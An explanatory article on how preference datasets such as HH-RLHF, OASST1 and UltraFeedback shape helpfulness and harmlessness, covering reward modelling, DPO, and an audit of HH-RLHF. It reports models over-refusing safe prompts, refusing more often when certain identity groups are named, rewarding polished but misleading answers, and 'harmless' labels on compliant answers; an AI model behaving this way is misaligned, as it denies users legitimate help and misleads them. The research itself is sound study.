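# What instruction-tuning and preference datasets teach about helpfulness and harmlessness, and what they leave out

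## What is a preference dataset, and what can it teach a model?

A large language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions, decline dangerous requests or keep to the point. Developers train these habits afterwards, largely with examples. Some examples show a good answer to a prompt. Others record a judgement about which of two or more answers is better, and a collection of these judgements is a preference dataset.

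Many developers keep their datasets private, so a few public ones have had an outsized influence on open research. For HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two model answers or, in a separate task, the more harmful one (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For OASST1, released in 2023, more than 13,500 volunteers wrote conversations and ranked the replies (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). For UltraFeedback, models from a pool of 17 answered about 64,000 prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4 model scored each answer on four aspects (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023, *UltraFeedback*).

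Broad labels such as "helpful" and "harmless" may also cover subtler qualities, such as preserving a user's own viewpoint or using an appropriate emotional tone, depending on what the examples contain and how training uses them.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

Demonstration data pairs a prompt with an example answer for the model to imitate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical prompt, which asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. A demonstration would pair this prompt with a list of five ideas. Training then makes the model more likely to produce that list, word by word, when given the prompt. Researchers call this instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning.

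A preference pair holds two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on these methods, gives an example in which both answers name the capital of France. One is just "Paris", and the other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The annotator (the person or AI model that compares the answers) picks the second, but the pair does not record why. The annotator may like detail, history, or simply a longer answer.

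Comparisons are attractive because judging is easier than writing. A person who could not compose a good poem can often tell which of two is better. But comparisons give less information than they seem to. Both answers in a pair can be wrong, since, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown.

The two kinds of example enter training at different points. To build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

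1. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and supervised fine-tuning on these gave a first chat model.
2. They ranked several model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score.
3. The chat model produced fresh answers to 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

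Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger but had not had this training. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proposed calling an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, the words most often used to describe the target of this training. A helpful assistant makes a clear, concise attempt at the task, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests. An honest one gives accurate information, is right about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and does not overstate its abilities. A harmless one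 avoids offence and discrimination, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care when its advice is sensitive or consequential.

Askell and colleagues chose the words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" because they are simple and memorable, but called them "subtle and ambiguous". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also describes the three qualities as loosely defined. They can conflict, too. An honest remark may hurt the feelings of the person it is meant to help, and helping one user build a bomb may harm others. Askell and colleagues add that what counts as harm varies with people, cultures and context.

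According to their notes, a helpful assistant should respond with "appropriate levels of sensitivity, insight, and discretion". But the notes don't explain how the appropriate tone for a widow differs from that for a job applicant, and an annotator given only the word "helpful" has to decide this alone with a single click.

### From clicks to scores

To train on comparisons, a developer has to turn them into numbers. The usual device is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

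P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives it 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices more probable, and the penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1.

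Much information is lost when preferences are turned into a reward. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers mark how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but reward-model training reduces such marks to a winner and a loser. The reward is also a single number, which according to Lambert has to combine helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the influence of the annotator's culture and the design of the screen.

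Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the reinforcement-learning step, which raises reward while a penalty holds the chat model close to its starting point. That problem has a known best solution: multiply the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, the same equation expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry compares two answers to the same prompt, so that term cancels, and the loss for one pair becomes

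L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The model in training assigns probability π(y|x) to answer y given x, and a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, assigns it π₀(y|x). The positive number β controls how close training keeps the model to that copy. σ is the function above, log is the natural logarithm, and training minimises the average of L over all pairs.

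At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and L is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the implied reward gap is only 0.14 and the implied chance of the recorded choice is 0.53, so the loss still pushes the model strongly in the same direction. Pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round get the most weight in each update.

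*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that DPO keeps two models in memory, while the older method, which trains a separate reward model, keeps four. It also finds that DPO is more sensitive to noisy labels, since it has no separate reward model to smooth them out. The choice of method affects what a dataset can convey less than one might expect, because both methods can train on the same pairs and neither has access to a contrast that the pairs lack.

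### Prompts, answers and labels

Where does the content of a preference dataset come from? Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, write the process as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(two answers, given the prompt) × Pr(label, given the answers and the prompt)

The factors correspond to three decisions: which prompts to use, which answers to sample, and which answer to choose. Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback in the same three stages. Only the last stage involves judging quality, but the first two limit what can be judged. If a dataset has no prompts about grief, it contains no direct evidence on how to answer them.

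Movva and colleagues call a preference measurable if the dataset could reveal it, because its paired answers differ in the relevant feature. Their example is the emphasis on secular or traditional values. If the two answers in every pair are both secular or both traditional, no amount of labelling will show which the annotators favour.

The way developers sample answers can therefore determine much of what a preference dataset can teach before annotators compare any of them. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose annotators were both told to start conversations about values. PRISM's developers sampled independently from 21 models, and the answers differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's developers asked a single model for four answers with diverse values. Those answers differ more in topic and content, with a fairly constant style.

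An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which answer the annotators chose. Movva and colleagues estimate it by regressing the label on the feature while holding length constant. This gives a correlation, so the feature may not be why the annotators chose that answer, but a reward model can still learn it.

The preferences people express are also not the same as what they report wanting. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* using PRISM, whose 1,396 participants first reported how much seven attributes of an answer mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers. Their stated priorities tracked how they perceived the answers on those attributes, but were a poor guide to the concrete features their ratings rewarded. Reading the annotators' instructions or asking annotators what they value is therefore a poor substitute for examining the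 pairs. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that observed feedback is only as informative as the process that elicited it.

### When the labels fit more than one standard

Suppose a user whose father has just died asks for help with a message to relatives. The developer samples two drafts from the model. Both are too cheerful for the occasion, and they differ only in length. The annotator picks the shorter one.

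This label carries information about length and none about tone. Consider two possible rewards, one that counts only brevity and one that also values gentleness, and add a third draft that the annotator never saw:

| Draft | Brevity | Gentleness | Reward 1: brevity | Reward 2: brevity + 3 × gentleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, cheerful (chosen) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: long, cheerful (rejected) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
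| C: long, gentle (never shown) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The two rewards are indistinguishable on the pair in the dataset. Both score A higher than B by 1, which gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.73 and a penalty of 0.31. They differ on draft C. Reward 1 gives the cheerful draft A a 0.73 probability of being preferred to C, while reward 2 gives C a 0.88 probability of being preferred to A.

This is called under-specification, because the labels fit several different standards of good behaviour equally well. Ten thousand more pairs of cheerful drafts wouldn't fix it, since they would give a very precise estimate of the value of brevity but no information about the value of gentleness. Estimating that would require pairs that compare a gentle draft with a cheerful one of similar length. If the gentle draft were always longer, the labels couldn't separate the effect of gentleness from the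 effect of length.

Rafailov and colleagues use the same word in a narrower sense. If an amount that depends only on the prompt is added to every reward, the Bradley-Terry probabilities stay the same, so the data can't determine that amount. This is harmless because rewards that differ only by such an amount lead to the same best chat model, whereas Rewards 1 and 2 lead to different ones.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured the harmful kind on Anthropic's helpfulness data. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five copies of a model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same comparisons, producing 25 reward models. Average accuracy on held-out pairs ranged from 66.7% to 69.2% across the sizes, with a spread of less than one point within each size. But when two reward models from different pretraining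 runs each picked the best of 16 fresh answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. Some of those choices may have been between near-identical answers, but that would less easily explain why the answers one reward model ranked highest received markedly lower scores from reward models with a different pretraining seed.

A model's pretraining partly determines the behaviour that the labels leave open. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical preference data from two starting points, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They then used the reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions favoured words of individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma versions favoured words of love and relationships. With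 77,000 pairs from one dataset, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate it, and with Qwen, a third family of models, a gap remained even then. One-word answers are very different from a condolence message, so this is indirect evidence about tone. But it suggests that labels can eventually outweigh a model's initial leanings on the traits they bear on, and that this may take a large number of labels.

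### Two working terms

In the bereavement case, the quality of an answer depends on affective calibration, which is how well the kind and strength of its emotional tone fit the person and situation. A cheerful condolence note has the wrong kind of tone, while an anguished reply about a lost umbrella is too strong.

Perspective preservation means keeping annotators' differing views in the data and keeping the user's viewpoint and voice in the answer. If three annotators prefer one answer and two prefer the other, a single "chosen" label doesn't record that two people disagreed. When a user asks an assistant to fix the grammar in a letter against a housing plan, the corrected letter should still oppose the plan and sound like its writer. The assistant doesn't have to share the objection to leave it in. This is different from sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense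 of accuracy or sound advice.

Both are working terms rather than established measures, and neither has a score. But they indicate what to look for in a dataset. For the housing letter, the dataset would need prompts in which users express their own views, pairs of edits in which one keeps the objection and the other weakens it, and annotators who noticed the difference.

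## What did Anthropic's annotators mean by helpful and harmless?

Anthropic mostly let the crowdworkers who annotated its data follow their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmless. Bai and colleagues wrote that their goal was to find out how well their training methods worked, "not to define or prescribe what 'helpful' and 'harmless' mean." They argued that human feedback is most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to turn into rules. They also hoped that a large and varied dataset would be about as worthwhile as a smaller one checked more carefully.

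Readers now have to infer the definitions of "helpful" and "harmless" from who the annotators were and which pairs of answers they saw.

### A small crowd

Most of the data came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where Anthropic invited US-based workers with the site's "Masters" qualification. About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read their conversations, kept the workers whose writing was most sophisticated and varied, and added freelancers from the site Upwork. This "select" group had about 30 people. A wider pool of Mechanical Turk workers contributed less regularly and mainly did red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour.

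A demographic survey drew replies from 28 select workers and 115 other workers. Among those who replied, 19 select workers and 94 others described themselves as white, and no select worker was 55 or older. The published results cover gender, age, ethnicity, sexual orientation, education and disability, but not religion or politics, which probably affect what a person finds offensive.

The researchers screened workers by their writing rather than by the quality of their labels, because writing was easier to check and they guessed that good writers would also judge well. When they later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 pairs, the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They called this poor, though they suspected that the sample was unusually hard. They also tried having workers review each other's conversations. Workers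 who raised difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores, so filtering on agreement would have removed some of the best conversations.

Some of this noise averages out in training. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on the crowdworkers' choices. On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Anthropic's reward model picked the better answer 86% of the time, compared with a reported human average of 75%. So the labels did carry information about these broad qualities. The model made three mistakes with high confidence, all about honesty. In each, it scored a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance.

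### The instructions

In the helpfulness task, a worker asked a model for help with anything that could be done in text, saw two answers, and picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continued from that answer. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

Anthropic gave these workers more guidance than its remarks about intuition suggest. In a page of expanded instructions, it asked them to reward thoughtful, honest attempts to help, of the kind a friend or an expert might make. In one of the page's graded examples, a user has just got a dog and wants it to get along with the family cat. Anthropic praised an answer that recommended introducing the animals slowly and giving each its own safe space. It criticised answers that asked for a description of the pets, cited an invented statistic, or mentioned the assistant's own son and his way with animals. Anthropic repeatedly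 warned workers about made-up facts and websites, yet they often preferred answers with broken links.

One passage ties tone to the situation. If a user describes a personal difficulty, "helping might involve showing empathy and understanding", whereas a practical question calls for a concise reply without unnecessary chatter. This is a rudimentary standard of affective calibration, but it distinguishes only two situations and gives no indication of how much empathy is too much. According to the same page, the assistant should always be polite and friendly, which would not help a worker choose between two condolence notes that are both polite and cheerful.

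Anthropic gave workers much less guidance on harm than on helpfulness. On a red-teaming screen headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", it asked them to draw out obnoxious, offensive and harmful replies. Partway through the project, it sent the select workers a message with further ideas. They could thank the AI for yesterday's tips on getting away with a bank robbery and ask for more. They could also count factual errors about vital information as harmful, so a confidently wrong answer could get the same label as a slur.

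Helpfulness also included some harmlessness, because according to the helpfulness instructions, a good assistant politely refuses a highly inappropriate request. This may have had little effect on the data, since workers in that task mostly asked for ordinary help.

### Where the comparisons came from

Anthropic collected the answers in three stages, using better models each time. Nearly all of them had 52 billion parameters.

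| Stage | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model trained to behave as if prompted with example helpful, honest and harmless dialogues | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with a reward model picking the best of several drafts, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models trained by reinforcement learning and updated roughly weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

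The researchers discarded comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference.

The last column shows that in about 95% of the red-teaming comparisons, workers chose between answers from the first and weakest model, which had not been trained on human preferences. The helpfulness data improved as the models did, but the harmlessness data mostly did not.

### Why the two goals collided

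In the red-teaming task, workers selected the *more* harmful of two answers, and the conversation continued from there. The other answer was then treated as the preferred one for training. Anthropic designed the task this way so that workers could fully exploit a model's weaknesses, which suited its other research on harmful behaviour. In early versions, some workers had found it confusing to provoke a model and then reward it for resisting.

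The drawback is that each conversation got worse as it went on, so after the first exchange the model was usually replying to a user it had already begun to help with something bad. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that such data is "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior". They advised anyone training harmless models to have users choose the better answer instead.

Reward models that Anthropic trained mainly on helpfulness data did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. A model that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50%, so a score well below that means the model had learned a rule that the other data contradicts. One plausible rule is to prefer the fuller, more cooperative answer, which would often be right when the user wants a recipe but wrong when the user wants help robbing a bank.

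Training on both kinds of data largely solved the problem for reward models, and larger ones performed better and depended less on the exact mixture. Chat models were harder to fix. Early in the project, many gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues attributed this to how easy the harmlessness task was. A model can score well on nearly every red-teaming prompt by learning to recognise such prompts and reply "I can't answer that". They would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it, but their data contained little guidance on how to answer that way. They partly corrected the imbalance by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's later method, Constitutional AI, replaced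 the crowdworkers' harm labels with a model's judgements based on written principles.

Helpfulness and harmlessness would sometimes conflict even with perfect data, because an assistant can't oblige a user who wants instructions for a murder and still be harmless. But a model that sends every grumbling user to a therapist isn't especially helpful or harmless. That failure comes from the examples and the training, so better examples could reduce it.

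### An audit of the "harmless" answers

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) examined HH-RLHF, including the quality of the answers it marks as harmless. By then, researchers had cited the dataset more than 1,000 times and used it to train more than 200 models.

They first compared the helpfulness part, which makes up about 73% of the data, with the harmlessness part. Words such as "oregano" and "squash" are far more common in the helpfulness part, while slurs and words about crime dominate the harmlessness part. They also used topic modelling, which groups texts by shared words, and found cooking, history and holidays in the helpfulness part and digital piracy, relationships and alcohol in the harmlessness part. The only topic in both parts was the conversation between human and assistant.

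The parts also differ in how often they mention certain groups. Chehbouni and colleagues searched the prompts for 50 identity terms. "Old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpfulness part, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness part. A model could therefore learn to associate some groups with requests for help and others with attacks.

Workers had very different ideas of what counted as an attack. The team sorted the red-teaming prompts into ten clusters, including racist language, theft, privacy, drugs and violence. One cluster held irrelevant questions, such as what noises dinosaurs made. Another worker asked what the AI would write with alphabet soup, while other prompts concerned rape and bestiality. The dataset has no label for severity, so a comparison about soup counts as much in training as one about a violent crime.

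The team then read the chosen answers. They developed categories on 400 conversations, then labelled a random sample of 4,200, or 10% of the conversations in this part. They labelled only how each chosen answer responded to the request, without disputing the workers' ideas of harm.

- **Acceptable, 11.8%.** The assistant declined for reasons of safety, or explained what was wrong. When a user called old people a burden to society, one reply said that this sounded unfair and offered to talk about it.
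- **Unhelpful, 44.5%.** The assistant did no harm because it failed to function. It misunderstood the question, repeated it or produced nonsense. Asked for a list of perverse words, one model replied with the placeholder "<one of the words from the list>".
- **Harmful, 43.7%.** The assistant went along with the request or insulted a group, and the worker had judged the alternative to be worse. In one case a user posing as a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. The answer marked as harmless asks whether the user has any homeless friends to choose from. The rejected answer suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well.

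So in this sample, only about one chosen answer in eight was something a developer would want a model to say.

These percentages depend on the auditors' judgement. They labelled each conversation once, and when they relabelled 400 of them, agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.50). Kappa is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Given how common each category was, 0.50 corresponds to agreement on about 70% of the conversations. Annotators split over whether one answer, which expressed a preference for the Black Lives Matter movement to be less confrontational, was harmful or acceptable.

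The overall shares changed little in the second round, so they are more reliable than any individual label. Even if the true share of acceptable answers were twice as high, it would still be under a quarter.

### What models learned from the data

To see how the data affects a model, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They chose small, older models because these had not been through extensive safety training. They trained each model on three versions of the dataset: the helpfulness part alone, the full dataset, and a filtered version without any prompt that contained one of the 50 identity terms. Filtering removed about 4% of the training examples.

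The team first trained the model to imitate the chosen answers for one pass through the data, then trained it with DPO for two passes with β at 0.1. They tested the results on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts only sound dangerous, such as a question about how Skynet wiped out humanity in the *Terminator* films. The models answered each prompt 25 times.

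| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| | Full | 33.74% | 61.24% |
| | Filtered | 23.18% | 49.18% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.08% | 1.40% |
| | Full | 16.00% | 44.24% |
| | Filtered | 17.17% | 39.34% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.13% | 0.98% |
| | Full | 25.95% | 62.54% |
| | Filtered | 21.41% | 59.30% |

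Training on the harmlessness data led the models to refuse roughly half of the unsafe prompts. Without it, they almost never refused anything, despite Anthropic's instruction that a helpful assistant should turn down inappropriate requests. The harmlessness data also made the models produce less toxic text on a separate test. Given prompts that were already toxic, GPT-2 Large had a 54% chance of generating something toxic at least once in 25 tries after training on the helpfulness data alone, and a 16% chance after training on the full dataset. The other two models improved less.

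But the models did not distinguish well between dangerous prompts and safe prompts that sounded dangerous. GPT-2 Large refused a third of the safe prompts. Pythia answered a question about how to terminate a contract with an apology for not understanding and a request to rephrase. "Sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2 Large's outputs after full training, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone.

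The team counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I am a computer program", so a confused apology would count as a refusal, and a refusal in other words might not. When asked about "liquidating" a group of people, one GPT-2 model called the situation very serious and urged the user to resolve it amicably. That response is reasonable but contains neither phrase. The 61.24% is therefore better read as a rate of refusing or apologising than as a rate of recognising danger.

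The differences between identity groups are more troubling. The team inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe XSTest prompts about nonsensical forms of discrimination. After full training, GPT-2 Large refused 92% of the prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% for "older" and 30% for "young". The rest of the wording can't explain the gap because only the identity term changed. The pattern roughly follows the distribution of the terms in the dataset, though GPT-2's pretraining may have contributed.

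The filtering results partly support the idea that the dataset causes this. Refusals of safe prompts fell for almost all of the identity terms. On XSTest as a whole, however, Pythia's refusals of safe prompts rose slightly, from 16.00% to 17.17%. GPT-2 Large's refusals fell by 10.6 percentage points on safe prompts, but by 12.1 points on unsafe ones. Much of the change in that model looks like a general drop in refusals rather than an improvement in telling safe prompts from unsafe ones.

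### Can two bad answers teach good behaviour?

Preference pairs can still be useful for training even though 88% of the chosen "harmless" answers were harmful or useless. Training on these pairs depends on the difference between the two answers, which can be informative even when both are bad.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this with UltraFeedback. They removed every answer by a model about as strong as the ones they planned to train, or stronger. Llama-3.2-3B initially averaged 57.8 on eight general benchmarks. Its average fell to 54.0 when it imitated the remaining chosen answers, but rose to 59.0 when it was instead trained with DPO on the same answers paired with worse ones. A larger Llama model fell from 63.9 to 56.1 with imitation and rose to 64.5 with DPO. The models could still improve by learning from the difference between weak answers,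 even though copying the better ones made them worse.

The direction matters, though. In a simpler experiment, Geng and colleagues took a model that normally put about six bold headings in an answer and trained it on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two. After DPO, the model averaged 81 headings per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. It had learned to add headings, and it added far more than any answer in the data contained.

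Something similar could happen with HH-RLHF. If the less harmful answer in a pair is often the one that misses the point, DPO may push a model towards missing the point. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived a formula that shows how strong the push can be. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

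π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × [p⁺(y|x) / p⁻(y|x)]^(1/β)

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the frequencies of answer y among the chosen and rejected answers to prompt x, and the other symbols are those of the previous section. With β at 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power. If "I don't understand" were 1.2 times as common among chosen answers as among rejected ones, its probability would grow about sixfold relative to an answer that was equally common in both. If it were equally common in both, DPO would give it no such boost. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the effect still depends on how common useless answers are in both groups. Chehbouni and colleagues measured this for chosen answers and did not report it for rejected ones.

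Poor pairs also seem to teach less than good ones. *AIR* (2025), a study of how preference datasets work, compared pairs with similar gaps in score but different overall quality. It found that training on pairs whose chosen answer scored at least 8 beat training on pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less by 9.35 points across its benchmarks. Pan and colleagues likewise found that improving the chosen answers consistently helped, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. They also argue that DPO has no direct way to promote a good answer that is absent from the data. The 81 headings show that a model can generalise beyond its examples, but it probably would not learn skilled negotiation from pairs that contrast a slur with an unresponsive reply.

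Collecting more answers may not supply the missing ones. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) found that sampling more answers to a poor prompt improved the best of them but still left a large gap between poor and good prompts. Red-teaming prompts are not necessarily poor in that sense, but if a model almost never gives a thoughtful refusal, annotators will rarely have one to choose.

These experiments all used general measures of quality, and none tested harmlessness on HH-RLHF. But they expose a problem in the audit's training experiment. Chehbouni and colleagues trained their models to imitate the chosen answers before applying DPO, so the excess refusals could have come from copying useless answers, from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers, or from both.

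Imitation could explain many of these refusals. A model that perfectly copied the sampled answers to red-teaming prompts would decline or fail to function 56.3% of the time, which is not far from GPT-2 Large's 61.24% refusal rate on XSTest's unsafe prompts. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ and many of the failures contain no apology that a phrase search would detect.

However, Anthropic's own models suggest that imitation isn't necessary. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning, rather than fine-tuning on the chosen answers, and still got exaggerated replies to sensitive questions. In one published sample, the model was asked how to get rid of homeless people and gave a familiar response, saying that it didn't understand the question and asking for clarification. The researchers generated 17 answers to each prompt and printed the one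 that their reward model ranked in the middle, so this was not an unlucky draw. A few samples from a different and much larger model can't settle what caused GPT-2's refusals, but they make it less likely that imitation alone was responsible.

A cleaner experiment would test the models after the imitation step and again after DPO. It could also train some models to imitate only the helpfulness answers, then run DPO on the full dataset. If those models still apologised to people asking about contracts, the comparisons would be the cause of the apologies.

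### How other researchers used the trade-off

Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed the 100 papers that Google Scholar ranked as most relevant among those citing Bai and colleagues. Fewer than half were about safety. They list only 16 that used the dataset itself, eight as a safety benchmark and eight to test optimisation methods.

Half of the surveyed papers mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, or an "alignment tax" (a loss of ability caused by safety training), and treated it as unavoidable. Chehbouni and colleagues object that this mistakes a limitation of one dataset for a general rule. Their criticism is mostly fair, although Bai and colleagues did write that the two goals often oppose each other. Bai and colleagues also found almost no alignment tax in their larger models. These matched or beat the versions without safety training on nearly all of their standard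 tests, while smaller models got worse.

The auditors recommend splitting up the "safety bundle" and treating its problems separately, with expertise suited to each. They point out that refusing any prompt containing the word "killing" is annoying, whereas refusing prompts that mention certain groups can reinforce existing inequalities.

More detailed labels would show which harms a dataset covers, but they can't improve the answers annotators have to choose from. BeaverTails, a later safety dataset, had annotators check answers against 14 categories of harm and rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, 45% of its preferred answers were still harmful, slightly more than their estimate for HH-RLHF.

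## What did OpenAssistant's volunteers write and reward?

OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote the questions and nearly all of the answers, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers judged answers that models had written. OASST1 therefore contains demonstrations as well as comparisons. LAION, a German non-profit that supports open machine-learning research, organised the project in 2023 to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. It gave contributors a long list of rules about what makes a good answer, while Anthropic had relied mostly on its crowdworkers' intuition.

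At the time, it was cheaper to have a model write the demonstrations. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 demonstrations generated by an OpenAI model, and estimated that others could reproduce the result for less than $600. Kilcher and colleagues objected that such data is limited in complexity and creativity because it depends on a fixed list of instruction types. It also tends to have the style of the model that wrote it. Volunteers bring more variety, but somebody has to recruit them, instruct them and clean up their contributions.

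### How a conversation grew

Each conversation in OASST1 is a tree. An initial prompt forms the root, several people can reply to it, and each reply can lead to a different follow-up. Any path down from the root is a dialogue in which user and assistant take turns. In an example that Open Assistant published with a later release, the root prompt asks why we can't divide by zero. Two replies explain why, and after one of them the user complains about irrational numbers.

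The website split the work into small tasks:

1. A volunteer wrote an initial prompt. So many people enjoyed this that a lottery decided which prompts to continue.
2. Other volunteers checked the prompt for spam and rule-breaking, and rated its quality. A bad prompt ended the tree.
3. Volunteers replied as the assistant, which often meant doing some research, or as the user, who could ask for clarification, follow up or change direction.
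4. Others labelled the replies in the same way as the prompts.
5. When a message had two or more assistant replies, volunteers ranked them from best to worst.

Kilcher and colleagues changed the settings as they went. The published settings were three reviews per message, three rankings per set of replies, at most two replies per message, and about nine messages per finished tree.

Because the work was split this way, little was lost when a volunteer left halfway through. But the "user" in a dialogue could be several people. One volunteer might open with a strong view about school uniforms, and another might write the user's next message. The dialogues therefore show how people imagine a conversation continuing, which may differ from how one person would pursue a real concern.

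### Moderators, points and trolls

Messages that several volunteers marked as spam disappeared automatically, and human moderators checked other reported messages. The moderators also had a "Trollboard", which listed the users who had received the most negative labels, reports and down-votes. Kilcher and colleagues checked the results with Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity. Deleted messages had an average toxicity score of 4.6%, and retained ones 1.0%. Both scores are low, the first partly because moderators also deleted messages for reasons such as factual errors or poor grammar, and deleting a message deleted every reply below it.

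Copying from ChatGPT was another problem. The project banned users it caught doing this and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". But its guidelines also told volunteers to warn users on high-risk topics that, as a language model, the assistant could be wrong. A volunteer who followed them could easily have written something that looked copied. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledged that some ChatGPT text probably remained.

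Volunteers earned points for completing tasks, and earned more for writing an assistant reply than for writing a prompt. Much of the reward for a reply came only if other users later ranked it highly, and its writer could lose points if they marked it as spam. According to LAION's technical documentation page *Get Leaderboard*, the site counted how many of each user's replies had ranked first, second and third.

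Writers therefore had a reason to care about what rankers liked. The project's guidelines put accuracy first, but labellers had less reason to be careful, because they would get through fewer messages in an hour if they checked every claim than if they went by whether a reply sounded right.

### What the large numbers count

The volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, producing 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. These are the figures usually cited, but finished conversations make up a much smaller part of the data.

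Of the 66,497 trees, 52,159 were single prompts still waiting in the lottery. Only 10,968 were complete, and these contained 92,365 messages. Kilcher and colleagues recommended the completed trees for most purposes, including instruction tuning. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) kept 22,079 English prompts from OASST1 after removing duplicates and checking lengths.

English and Spanish dominate the dataset. Kilcher and colleagues attributed the English to the project's origins in the English-speaking open-source community, and the Spanish to publicity from prominent figures in Spanish machine learning. So the mix of languages reflects who heard about the project more than any plan to represent the world's speakers.

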